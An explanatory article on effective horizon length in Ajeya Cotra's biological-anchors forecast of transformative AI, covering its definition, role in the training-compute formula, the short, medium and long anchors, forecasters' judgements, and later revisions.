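# Effective horizon length and the data cost of training transformative AI

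## What effective horizon length means

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience a machine-learning model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt its performance. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, introduced the quantity in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. She used it to estimate how much data, and therefore computation, it would take to train such a system. In her estimate, both rise in direct proportion to the horizon. For models of the same size, a task that gives feedback only after a year of experience would thus take about thirty million times as much data and computation to learn as one that gives feedback every second. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and readers of the draft questioned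 the proportional rule from the start.

### Machine-learning terms

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers, usually by gradient descent. In gradient descent, a program runs the network on some data, measures the error, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, moves each one a small step in that direction, and repeats. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and the training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run.

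In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, as when a photograph is labeled "dog". In reinforcement learning, the model instead acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. The model's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the start to the final reward.

Developers of language models combine these methods. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller amount of material closer to the model's intended job. Cotra sketched how developers might train a model to answer customer service calls. They would pretrain it on text from the internet, fine-tune it to predict what human representatives said in transcripts of past calls, then improve it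 by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its own calls.

### Why the forecast needed a figure for training data

According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra asked in which year an AI project might be able to attain the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would perform per second of experience. This left open how many seconds of experience it would need in training.

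Cotra gave a little weight to the possibility that training would take as much data as a human upbringing. But AI systems at the time learned far more slowly than people do. By her figures, professional players of the video game Dota 2 train for a few years, whereas OpenAI's Dota system went through about 7,000 years of play. So the estimates she trusted most combined two quantities. The first was the number of data points, which she extrapolated from how data needs had grown with parameter count in existing networks. The second was the amount of experience each data point requires, which is the effective horizon length.

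In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay guide to the report, Karnofsky explains the intuition that a million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task. He writes that the report's technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis.

### The subjective second

Models run at very different speeds, so clock time is a poor measure of experience. The report instead uses the subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. In the report's example, which Epoch AI quotes, people read about 3 to 4 words of non-technical prose per second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process 3 to 4 words. A model that performs 1,000 times as many operations per second as the brain, and reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second, therefore performs about as many operations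 per subjective second as the brain does in one second.

The assumed reading speed of 3 to 4 words per second is accurate enough. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English at 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, or 4.0 and 4.3 words per second. These speeds are at or just above the top of the assumed range, but the difference hardly matters because plausible values of effective horizon length run from one subjective second to about a billion.

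Training data can be measured in subjective time. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts into about 3,000 subjective years of reading, at roughly three tokens per subjective second. Subjective time can pass much faster than real time, and Cotra imagines a model that spends a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few real hours.

### The definition and what makes horizons long

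Ajeya Cotra defines effective horizon length (H) as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a chosen level of confidence whether a "perturbation" has made its performance better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition at length. A perturbation is a small change to the model's parameters, like the change made by one step of gradient descent. If two copies of a model differ only by one such change and both are scored on the same task, random variation in the scores will at first obscure the difference between them. H is the amount of experience needed before that difference becomes clear.

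Elementary statistics gives a feel for what drives H (this is a gloss on the definition, not part of it). Suppose the two copies differ by *d* in their average score per attempt, and single attempts scatter around the average with standard deviation σ. The number of attempts needed for a fixed level of confidence then grows as (σ/*d*)². If each attempt lasts *T* subjective seconds,

H ∝ *T* × (σ/*d*)².

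Attempts that last twice as long double H, and scores that are twice as noisy quadruple it.

The passage that AI Futures Project quotes goes on to list reasons why H might differ by orders of magnitude between problems. One is that true scores may be rare. Writing prose has a short horizon if every word is corrected, but a horizon of subjective years if an overseer grades only the finished novel. When true scores are rare, developers tend to use a proxy, such as customers' ratings of a support call instead of whether the fault went away. If the proxy is noisy, they have to average it over many calls. Bias is a worse problem, because more ratings only increase confidence in the wrong answer (customers may prefer a friendly failure to a brusque success), and developers still need to get the true score from another source.

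The consequences of an action may also take a long time to play out, or depend so heavily on chance that good decisions often end badly and any single outcome carries little information. Some inputs are also very important but very rare. Suppose one support call in 10,000 reports a gas leak. A change that affects only how the model handles gas leaks makes no difference to the other 9,999 calls. At three minutes a call, an informative case turns up about once every 1.8 million subjective seconds, or three weeks, even though every call is short.

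For these reasons, reinforcement learning problems tend to have longer horizons than supervised ones, though according to the passage, horizons can vary a lot within both groups.

### From one token to several years

Next-token prediction has the shortest horizon in the range. Training can score the prediction at every position immediately against the token that comes next in the text, so the horizon is about one token, or a third of a subjective second at the rate implied by the GPT-3 figure.

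If the model only has to judge whether each sentence in the same text is true or false, Epoch AI suggests that the effective horizon might be the length of the sentence, which is 5 to 7 subjective seconds for a sentence of 20 words. The text is no harder to read, but the model gets one correction per sentence instead of one per token. Under the proportional rule, it therefore has to read about twenty times as much text to collect the same number of data points.

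Running a company is at the long end of the range. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a forum post on the idea that training cost scales with the length of feedback loops, compares it with balancing a pole on one's hand. The pole gives feedback in under a second and the company after months or years, so the post puts the gap at up to eight orders of magnitude. (Three years is about 95 million seconds.) Running a company combines nearly everything that lengthens a horizon. Quarterly figures are only a proxy, luck has a large effect on results, and the crisis that decides the firm's fate may come once a decade. AI Futures Project adds that a model in a data centre can't practise founding companies a billion times a day.

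However, the horizon for this task could be shorter than several years. An owner who decides to sell can usually explain the decision as a chain of short steps: the offer is good because it is more than the firm is worth, and the firm isn't worth more because growth would need many more users and there is no plan for finding them. Cotra argues that if a model could learn each kind of step from quick feedback and then string the steps together, a problem that looks long would have a short horizon. Karnofsky makes the same point with an essay, which a model might write by repeating the task "write a good next sentence". H therefore depends on both the task and how the model is trained on it, and how far the hardest tasks can be broken up this way is an open question.

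Many tasks also mix skills whose horizons differ. Cotra offers a toy case in which a simulated body with many joints has to learn to move at all, which takes *N* parameters and gives feedback at every step, and also has to learn to go left, which takes *M* parameters and pays off only after 10,000 steps. She suggests that the horizon of the whole problem might be something like

(*N* × 1 + *M* × 10⁴) / (*N* + *M*).

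With a million parameters for moving and a hundred for choosing a direction, this comes to about 2 steps. She was unsure how well the example represents real training, because it is very hard to say what fraction of a network serves a given skill.

### An objection to the definition

One reader of the draft wrote in a forum comment that the term's units and motivation were confusing. "How much data" sounds like a quantity of information, but H is measured in subjective seconds, and in the formula for training compute it seems to be in subjective seconds per sample. The reader granted that one could convert data into seconds by asking how long a brain needs to process it, but called this a leap of faith. The reader also questioned the motivation because the forecast requires the amount of experience that goes into one data point, and a test about perturbations looked like a roundabout way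 to find it.

Cotra answers most of the complaint about units in Part 3 of the report. She multiplies FLOP per subjective second by subjective seconds per effective horizon and by the number of effective horizons, which gives a total in FLOP. Each data point is one effective horizon of experience. Converting data into subjective seconds is a convention. It is reasonable for text, because people read at fairly steady speeds, but less so for material that people have no natural speed for processing, such as raw sensor logs. Waiting time is also a problem. A model that makes a business decision and then sits idle for three months processes almost no data in that time, so those months add almost nothing to H, although they matter a great deal to whoever is running the training. An effective horizon of years for running a company therefore makes sense only if the model is working on the company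 throughout.

The complaint about the perturbation test is stronger. Taken literally, the test gives no single number, because the result depends on the size of the perturbation and the confidence required. If the perturbation is tiny, it would take a great many tokens to tell even a next-token predictor from its perturbed copy by their scores. Yet Cotra puts the horizon for learning to produce grammatical English close to one token. So in practice, H is the amount of experience between one usable piece of feedback and the next.

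Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made that reading explicit in a summary he posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report. He counts each stretch of activity lasting one effective horizon as one data point, and defines the effective horizon as the smaller of the task's actual length and 1/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ is a number just below 1, and a reinforcement learning program multiplies a reward by it for each step of delay. If γ = 0.999, then 1/(1 − γ) is 1,000 steps. This version is easy to compute, but it accounts only for delay and leaves out noisy scores and rare inputs.

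The perturbation test arguably works better for comparing tasks. If assessing the same sort of perturbation with the same confidence takes 100 times as much data on one task as on another, a fair first guess is that the slower task also needs 100 times as much training data. The report's author seems to have had something like this in mind. When another reader asked why data should grow in proportion to H, she predicted that inserting a blank frame between every two frames of an Atari game would simply double the computation needed for training. But the ratio may depend on the perturbation, and running a company differs from a short task in more ways than added blank frames. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that the idea may offer qualitative insight but that quantitative predictions from it are quite hard to make. The definition seems to have a similar limitation, since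 it is precise in artificial cases but requires judgement for the tasks that matter most to a forecast of transformative AI.

### Episode length, context length and planning depth

H can be much shorter or longer than an episode. A typical game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but Cotra notes that OpenAI's system reached strong play with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, largely because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game. For the support call, her conservative value is the length of the call, a few minutes. Her best guess is well below that, because much of what the model must learn is English and because the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. In the gas leak example, H is far longer than an episode.

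Context length is the amount of text that a model can take in at once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, about ten minutes of reading, but it received feedback on every token during pretraining. A longer context gives a model access to older information without changing how often it receives feedback.

Planning depth, meaning how far ahead a model's choices take account of their consequences, can be longer or shorter than H. Small children brush their teeth for the approval of an adult in the room, though the benefit comes years later. The adult has looked ahead for them and rewards them right away, and Cotra thinks human overseers could do the same for a model. In her toy case of the simulated body, the reward for going left is 10,000 steps away, but the policy that earns it ("keep going left") involves no planning.

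Effective horizon length (H) differs from two measures with similar names. One is the "effective horizon" in reinforcement learning theory. The other is the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's measure is the length of the tasks that finished models can complete, as its researcher David Rein explains in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). H instead concerns the feedback a model receives during training.

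## How horizon length sets the compute estimate

Cotra calculates the training compute for a transformative model with one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The remaining part, *K* × *P*^α, is the number of data points the model needs, which depends on its parameter count *P* and two constants, *K* and α. Each data point lasts one effective horizon, so *H* × *K* × *P*^α is the total training experience in subjective seconds. Multiplying this by *F* gives the training compute in FLOP.

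### Computation per second and parameter count

The central value for *F* is 10¹⁶. Cotra estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, then multiplies by ten because she doubts that the network designs of 2020 were as efficient as the brain. She had some evidence for this from other technologies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who advised her on the report, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

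Parameter count follows from *F*. In typical networks of the time, each forward pass, in which the network processes one input, used about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter. Cotra expected a transformative model working at human speed to need 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. A language model that handles one token per pass needs a few passes per second to keep up with human speech and reading, and a model with a fighter pilot's reactions needs about ten. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second could have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters.

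She chose a ratio of about 30, which gives *P* ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 10, but she thought higher ratios somewhat more likely because models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives developers a reason to aim for higher ratios.

### The number of data points

The exponent α determines how quickly data needs grow with model size. At Cotra's central value of 0.8, a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points.

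*K* sets the overall level. Cotra uses *K* = 1,700 when she estimates the cost of training a model to pick up new video games. (As printed, that calculation has 10¹¹ in the place of the parameter count, but its answer of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP only comes out with the 3 × 10⁹ parameters that she assumes in the text, so 1,700 does seem to be the constant she used.) For a transformative model, the same constant gives

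1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points,

or about two for every parameter. Multiplying by *F* gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of horizon. *H* is then the only number missing.

### Three bands of horizon

Cotra had no measurement of the horizon a transformative model would need, and she thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. She divided the range, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three bands, which give the short, medium and long neural network anchors. The range starts at one second because that is close to the shortest horizons of problems developers were already solving. It ends at 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, because that is longer than people in the ancestral environment needed to grow up and reproduce.

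Within each band, she gives the horizon a log-uniform distribution, so each tenfold range within the band is equally likely. In the short band, the horizon is as likely to be between 1 and 10 seconds as between 100 and 1,000. The median of a log-uniform distribution is the square root of the product of its endpoints, so the short band's median is √(1 × 1,000), or about 32 seconds.

The draft's text starts the long band at 8.8 hours, almost certainly by mistake, since that is the median of the medium band. The text also says that every band spans three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that the long band has a median of about a year. Both statements fit the range Epoch AI gives, 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds. A band from 8.8 hours to 10⁹ seconds would span four and a half orders of magnitude and have a median of about two months.

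The table shows what the formula gives at each median horizon, next to the medians that Cotra and Epoch AI report for the same anchors. All horizons are in subjective time.

| Anchor | Range of *H* | Median *H* | Formula with *K* = 1,700 (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Epoch AI's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 10³² |
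| Medium | 1,000 to 10⁶ seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds (32 years) | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 10³⁷ |

At a horizon of 32 seconds, 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points amount to about 660 million subjective years of experience, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-3. At a horizon of one year, they amount to 650 trillion. Cotra notes that a model on the long anchor would probably have to perform thousands of forward passes per second during training, because at human speed the training run would take too long.

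### Why the three sets of figures differ

With *K* = 1,700, the formula gives more computation than Cotra's medians, by factors of about 20, 7 and 2 for the short, medium and long horizons. It exceeds Epoch AI's medians by factors of about 2, 7 and 20. The two published sets agree on the medium anchor, but Cotra's long median is ten million times her short one, while the ratio in Epoch AI's summary is 100,000. The formula's ratio falls between these, at one million, because the median horizons differ by that factor.

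Epoch AI doesn't say why its medians differ from Cotra's. All of these figures are round numbers, and *Draft report on AI timelines* warned that its particular estimates were "very much in flux" and that it might contain errors.

Part of the trouble may be that *K* was never settled. At one stage, the report's accompanying quantitative model had a median of about 1.6 × 10¹¹ data points for a model with 10¹² parameters. With α = 0.8, this implies that *K* is about 40, far below 1,700. With *K* at 40, the formula gives about 5 × 10³⁰, 5 × 10³³ and 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP for the three anchors. Each published median lies between the results for the two values of *K*.

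One reader of the draft did a similar calculation with about 10¹³ data points and got *H* × 10²⁹ FLOP, whereas Cotra's distributions centred on about *H* × 10³⁰. The reader suspected that the results differed because Cotra had combined whole probability distributions, while the hand calculation only multiplied their medians. That could explain an overall difference of a factor of ten, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the anchors are further apart in one set of medians than in the other.

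The absolute compute estimate is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of ten, even for someone who accepts the whole method. But *F*, *K* and *P*^α cancel out when two horizons are compared, so the formula implies that a horizon of one year requires a million times as much compute as a horizon of 32 seconds.

### How uncertain the other inputs are

In this model, the neural network anchors differ only in *H*. From the bottom of the short band to the top of the long band, *H* increases by nine orders of magnitude, and training compute increases by the same factor.

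However, model size also has a very wide range. Cotra allowed for roughly three orders of magnitude of error in either direction when she estimated how large a transformative model would be compared with the brain. An error in *F* also counts almost twice, because she derives parameter count from *F* and models with more parameters need more data. A model that performs ten times as many FLOP per second has ten times as many parameters and needs 10^0.8, or about 6, times as many data points, so training it takes about 60 times as much compute. Three orders of magnitude either way in *F* therefore become more than five either way in training compute, for a total range of about eleven.

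On paper, then, *F* contributes at least as much uncertainty as *H*. The short anchor, for example, has a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, but its distribution is so wide that it includes amounts of computation companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra thought such low values unlikely because, if that much computation were enough, a company would probably have already used it to train a transformative model. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the training compute of DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 10% of the probability from the short anchor and less than 5% from each of the other two.

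She still called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. She doesn't compare the two ranges directly, but there is a reasonable case for her view. Her distribution for *F* has a central value, with the brain as a reference point, and the extremes are much less likely than the middle. She had no comparable best guess for *H*. An error in *F* also shifts all three anchors together, so correcting it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

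The exponent α could matter just as much. In the comments on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, one reader considered values of α from 0.3 to 1.6, a range that the scatter of published measurements seemed to allow. Using rough mental arithmetic, the reader estimated that the number of data points could be as low as 10⁷ or as high as 10²⁴.

That calculation probably overstates the problem, because it applies each exponent to the entire parameter count and ignores what is known about how much data existing models need. Cotra's quantitative model instead started from an estimate for a model with 10¹² parameters and used α to extrapolate by a factor of 300, to 3 × 10¹⁴. Over that range, changing α from 0.3 to 1.6 multiplies the number of data points by about 1,700 (the resemblance to *K* is a coincidence), or a little over three orders of magnitude. Cotra also notes that uncertainty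 about the exponent has less effect on another of her estimates, which assumes a model with far fewer parameters, closer in size to existing ones.

The evidence on α has also improved since 2020. Chinchilla, a set of experiments with language models, gave an exponent of 1, and *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes it as the most careful measurement at scale for language. According to the forum post *Link: Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, this result directly implies that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times as much computation as Cotra had estimated, since (10⁵)^0.2 = 10. But the post adds that the same experiments showed earlier training runs had been inefficient, so developers could reach any given level of performance with less computation than people had thought.

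The starting estimate for a model with 10¹² parameters was itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, but this uncertainty is small compared with the range of nine orders of magnitude in horizon length.

### What a longer horizon means in years

Cotra's assumptions about the supply of computation can be used to estimate how much a longer horizon would delay transformative AI. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings per year, so the computation a project can effectively afford grows tenfold about every two and a half years.

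So each tenfold increase in *H* delays the forecast by about two and a half years while the trends last. The median horizons of the short and long anchors differ by a factor of a million, which adds about 15 years. The gap in her forecast is longer because she expected the trends to run out. For example, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and assumed prices would level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. A tenfold error in *H* is therefore tolerable in a forecast that looks decades ahead, but a millionfold error could change the answer from a few decades to a century or more.

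### The assumption that cost is proportional to horizon

*H* appears only once in the formula. The number of data points, *K* × *P*^α, depends on the model's size and doesn't change with the horizon. A model that gets feedback once a year needs as many pieces of feedback as a model of the same size that gets it every second.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* turns this into the testable claim that every task has the same exponent for model size and the horizon changes only the multiplier. Suppose someone trained models of many sizes on several tasks and plotted the required computation against model size on logarithmic axes. If the claim is right, the tasks would form parallel lines, and the vertical distance between any two lines would be the logarithm of the ratio of those tasks' horizons. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum post about experiments of this kind,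 also describes effective horizon length as a multiplier in the scaling law. Confirming the proportional rule would require both parallel lines and distances between them that match the horizons.

Cotra could not settle this with the data she used to estimate *K* and α. She relied mainly on supervised learning and language modelling, where feedback comes quickly, and extended the result to reinforcement learning by counting each effective horizon as one data point. Estimating the scaling law from reinforcement learning runs of the time would have changed the result by about a factor of ten. Even those runs used games, with horizons far shorter than the months or years of the long anchor.

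Cotra presented the proportional rule as her initial expectation. The reader who questioned it also suggested putting some probability on other forms, such as a logarithmic or exponential relationship. Cotra agreed that uncertainty about the form was "a big deal". She thought it was already making her give more weight to the short anchor and to the possibility that all her anchors were too low.

The formula assumes that total experience grows as *H*^β with β = 1. If β were 0.5, the number of data points would fall as the horizon grows, perhaps because much of what the model learns from quick feedback carries over to slow tasks. With the short anchor still at 2 × 10³² FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds, training at a horizon of one year would then take 1,000 times as much compute as the short anchor instead of a million times as much. The total would be 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, the same as the medium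 anchor in the original calculation. If β were 1.2, longer tasks would need more data points, and each data point would also be longer. Training at a horizon of one year would then take about 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP, roughly 16 times the original figure.

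## How forecasters judged the horizon that would be needed

Cotra chose her range of horizons, from one second to 32 years, by judgement, after thinking through particular tasks and talking to researchers, including her advisers Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (she warns that her report doesn't represent either man's views). Such judgements are weak evidence about the true value of *H*, because nobody had trained a large model on year-long feedback and people who discuss a question don't reach independent answers. The forecasters' reasons are more useful than their numbers, because they show which facts about training would change the estimate.

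### The average horizon when training mixes tasks

A transformative model would need skills with very different horizons, just as StarCraft requires both constant reflexes and a strategy for the whole game. The formula for training compute takes a single *H*, so a forecaster has to average the horizon over all the data points. Cotra had heard three views of what that average would be.

Some researchers expected short-horizon prediction to make up most of the training. They thought that a model learning to predict what comes next would also learn concepts useful for almost everything else, and would then need very little fine-tuning to reach human level on longer-horizon tasks. The average horizon would therefore stay close to that of prediction, about one second.

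"Very little" is relative to the whole training run. A year is about 32 million seconds, so year-long data points add less than a second to the average if they make up less than one in 32 million of the total. The formula with *K* = 1,700 gives a brain-sized model 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, and one in 32 million of those is about 20 million. This view therefore allows for a huge amount of slow training, provided that the fast training is at least as large, and doesn't require a model to master slow tasks from a handful of examples.

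Others expected long-horizon behaviour to dominate the average horizon. They thought some abilities, especially learning difficult new skills efficiently, need long horizons for a sizeable share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%. If 1% of data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is about 3.7 days, of which the short data points contribute about one second. If 10% last a year, the average is about 37 days. Spreading the data evenly over the ten powers of ten from 1 to 10⁹ seconds gives about 3.5 years.

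Cotra also considered using the human genome to estimate the share of data points that are long-horizon. The genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, which may limit how much we could have inherited from evolution's learning over long horizons. If the long-horizon part of the problem needs only that many parameters, compared with 3 × 10¹⁴ for the whole network, her exponent of 0.8 implies that about one data point in 30,000 would be long-horizon. If each of those takes five years, the average horizon is about an hour and a half, far below the result for a 1% share of year-long data points. She found the genome "somewhat plausible" as a guide to this share, though she doubted that researchers could quickly design a network with so few parameters for the long-horizon part.

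On the third view, the number of data points falls off exponentially as the horizon gets longer, because skills from short tasks carry over to longer ones, but only partly. A fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on. With ten horizons (1, 10, 100 and so on up to 10⁹ seconds), and with everything that remains assigned to the longest, the average is

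*q* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*⁸) + *r*⁹, where *r* = 10 × (1 − *q*).

Each step up makes the data points ten times longer and multiplies their number by 1 − *q*, so *r* is the net change in the total experience they require. Cotra gives the results for *q* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8. The table's other rows use the same formula.

| *q* | Share of data points lasting 10⁹ seconds | Average horizon | Band |
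|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | Long |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | Long |
| 0.7 | 1 in 51,000 | 7.4 hours | Medium |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | Short |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | Short |

Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the average, and so the training compute, by a factor of about 150,000. Even at *q* = 0.8, the longest data points account for more than half of the 15-minute average, although only one in two million is that long. To use this model, a forecaster would have to know how rare the rarest kind of training could be, and Cotra doesn't argue for any particular *q*.

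She started out most sympathetic to the view that long horizons dominate, and ended up "very uncertain" which view was right. She also thought different intuitions about this were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive.

### The probabilities in the 2020 report

Cotra gave the short anchor a probability of 20%, the medium anchor 30% and the long anchor 15%. She gave 5% to the anchor based on a human lifetime of learning, 10% to the one based on the genome and 10% to the one based on the whole of evolution. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that training would take more computation than any of these anchors implied.

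She treated the long anchor as a "naive default". It assumes that data needs grow with model size as they do for existing models, that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution is a fair guide to the horizon for learning this ability. It also assumes that developers find no shortcut. She thought there was an 80% chance that the computation it estimates, or less, would be enough, and divided that 80% among the long anchor and the anchors that require less computation.

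She gave the short anchor 20% because several shortcuts might work together. Developers might find quick proxies for slow results or break long problems into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks might transfer to long ones. Her example of transfer was arithmetic. A large enough model trained on sums of increasing size will probably learn the rules, and can then handle sums much larger than those it trained on.

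She thought the medium anchor most likely, partly because a model that can handle hours or days of work should be able to do much more than one limited to seconds or minutes. Some valuable work also comes in pieces of about that length. A venture capitalist, for example, spends much of the job studying new companies and deciding whether to invest in each, and parts of law, consulting and medicine are similar. The medium band was also closer to her default. If the naive horizon is several months, or about 10⁷ seconds, shortcuts that shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude bring it to between three hours and a day, while reaching the short band would take a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude.

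The long anchor's 15% was what remained of the 80%. Cotra gives no separate argument for it, so it is weak evidence of her view on long horizons in particular. The 80% was also uncertain, as she could see how someone might put it closer to a third. That would change the forecast more than moving ten points from one band to another.

All of these probabilities also refer to 2020 methods. She expected that shortcuts would take years of engineering, and that reducing horizons to a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time, but hers kept the probabilities fixed. By her own reasoning, it was therefore somewhat too pessimistic about later decades.

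### Cheap fine-tuning after short-horizon pretraining

Two participants in a forum discussion of the report debated how a short average horizon might come about. One was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned from such quick feedback, and pointed out that a short average still leaves room for a good deal of practice at plans that last days. The other had discussed the report with its author and remembered making a similar argument to her, that a developer could use nearly all the computation for pretraining and a negligible amount to fine-tune the model on the slow, transformative task. The second participant said this had been an important reason for the probability they put on short horizons, and thought it was probably an important reason for hers too.

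They still assigned different probabilities. The first gave 50% to short horizons, 20% to medium and 10% to long, and the second gave 30%, 40% and 10%. When the second put all the probability on short horizons, the median date for transformative AI moved about ten years earlier, to 2041. The first had done the same and got 2031. Both had also adjusted other inputs. Neither remembered those changes as large, but they apparently mattered about as much as the choice of horizon.

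The exchange gives a plausible mechanism but no evidence that the fine-tuning would need little data. GPT-3 couldn't provide much evidence either. Cotra had noted that its successes were mostly on tasks a person finishes in under a minute, so they didn't show whether skills from pretraining carry over to work that takes days.

The two also disagreed about what *H* describes. The first participant thought it was the average experience per data point in an actual training run, and suggested that people might have a horizon of about a second because the brain updates constantly. The second replied that *H* is a property of the task, regardless of the learning algorithm. After rereading the definition, the second conceded that it fitted the first interpretation, probably because the report considered training a model for a single job. But the second still argued that a forecast should give different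 dates for a human-level summariser and a human-level personal assistant, even if both start from the same pretraining, and that *H* was the only input that could distinguish them.

This is a problem for the view that short-horizon prediction dominates. If pretraining accounts for nearly all the training compute, the average horizon is about a second for both systems, and the formula gives the same training compute for any two models of the same size. The assistant may well be harder to build, but the difference then has to come from something other than the horizon, such as a larger model or more fine-tuning.

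### Cotra's change of mind in 2022

In 2020, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised it to 35%, and put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Several of her reasons for the increase concerned the horizon.

One was a lower bar for "transformative". She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting much faster AI progress would soon produce systems that could do the rest. A model for one field can be smaller, and she thought AI development was especially suited to training on short tasks.

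Cotra had also stopped thinking that the first transformative models must learn new skills as efficiently as people. That requirement had raised her median horizon to several hours. Without it, short-horizon training looked much more promising, and she began to give significant probability to reaching transformative AI by simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of the brain. The original short anchor had a median horizon of 32 seconds, whereas a pure language model has one of about a second, so this option needs roughly a thirtieth of the computation. The version she thought most likely included some reinforcement learning after pretraining, with far less data than the pretraining run.

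These changes aren't evidence against the proportional rule. Cotra wrote that she had seen little sign in those two years that models could master slow, difficult skills with less compute than she had assumed. She still expected long feedback loops to require a lot of compute, but had come to think that the first transformative model could be trained without them.

She also acknowledged the social pressures on her estimate. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to revise too slowly. But most people around her already expected transformative AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. It is hard to say which pressure was stronger, but agreement within such a group is little evidence beyond the reasons its members give.

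### Later forecasts

Some forecasters rejected the parameter altogether. One forum critic argued that if horizon length had a large effect, machine-learning papers would discuss it and include it in their scaling laws. This objection to the 2020 report is weak because the scaling laws available then came mainly from tasks with quick feedback, and so couldn't have shown the effect of slow feedback even if it was large.

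Other forecasters use "horizon length" to mean something different. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses it for the length of the tasks that trained models complete. The post calculates that if this length doubles every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. This extrapolation starts from what existing systems can do, so it doesn't require an estimate of *H*.

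The outcome of the original forecast can't easily show whether its horizons were right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, finds that the forecast did well on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithmic efficiency improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% the forecast assumed. Over five years, that is a factor of 243 instead of 3.7, so the forecast would overstate the computation needed by a factor of about 65, the same error that a horizon 65 times too long would produce.

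## What learning theory says about horizon and data

Suppose a model learns from episodes of *T* steps and gets one reward at the end of each episode. If it needs *N* episodes, it processes *N* × *T* steps in total. Cotra's proportional rule therefore holds if *N* is the same for short and long episodes. Theoretical results range from *N* not depending on *T* to *N* growing exponentially with *T*.

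### Noise in the policy gradient

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to language models through policy gradients, which make the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a basic version called REINFORCE. Each action is one token, the reward arrives only when the response is complete, and every token is credited with that same reward.

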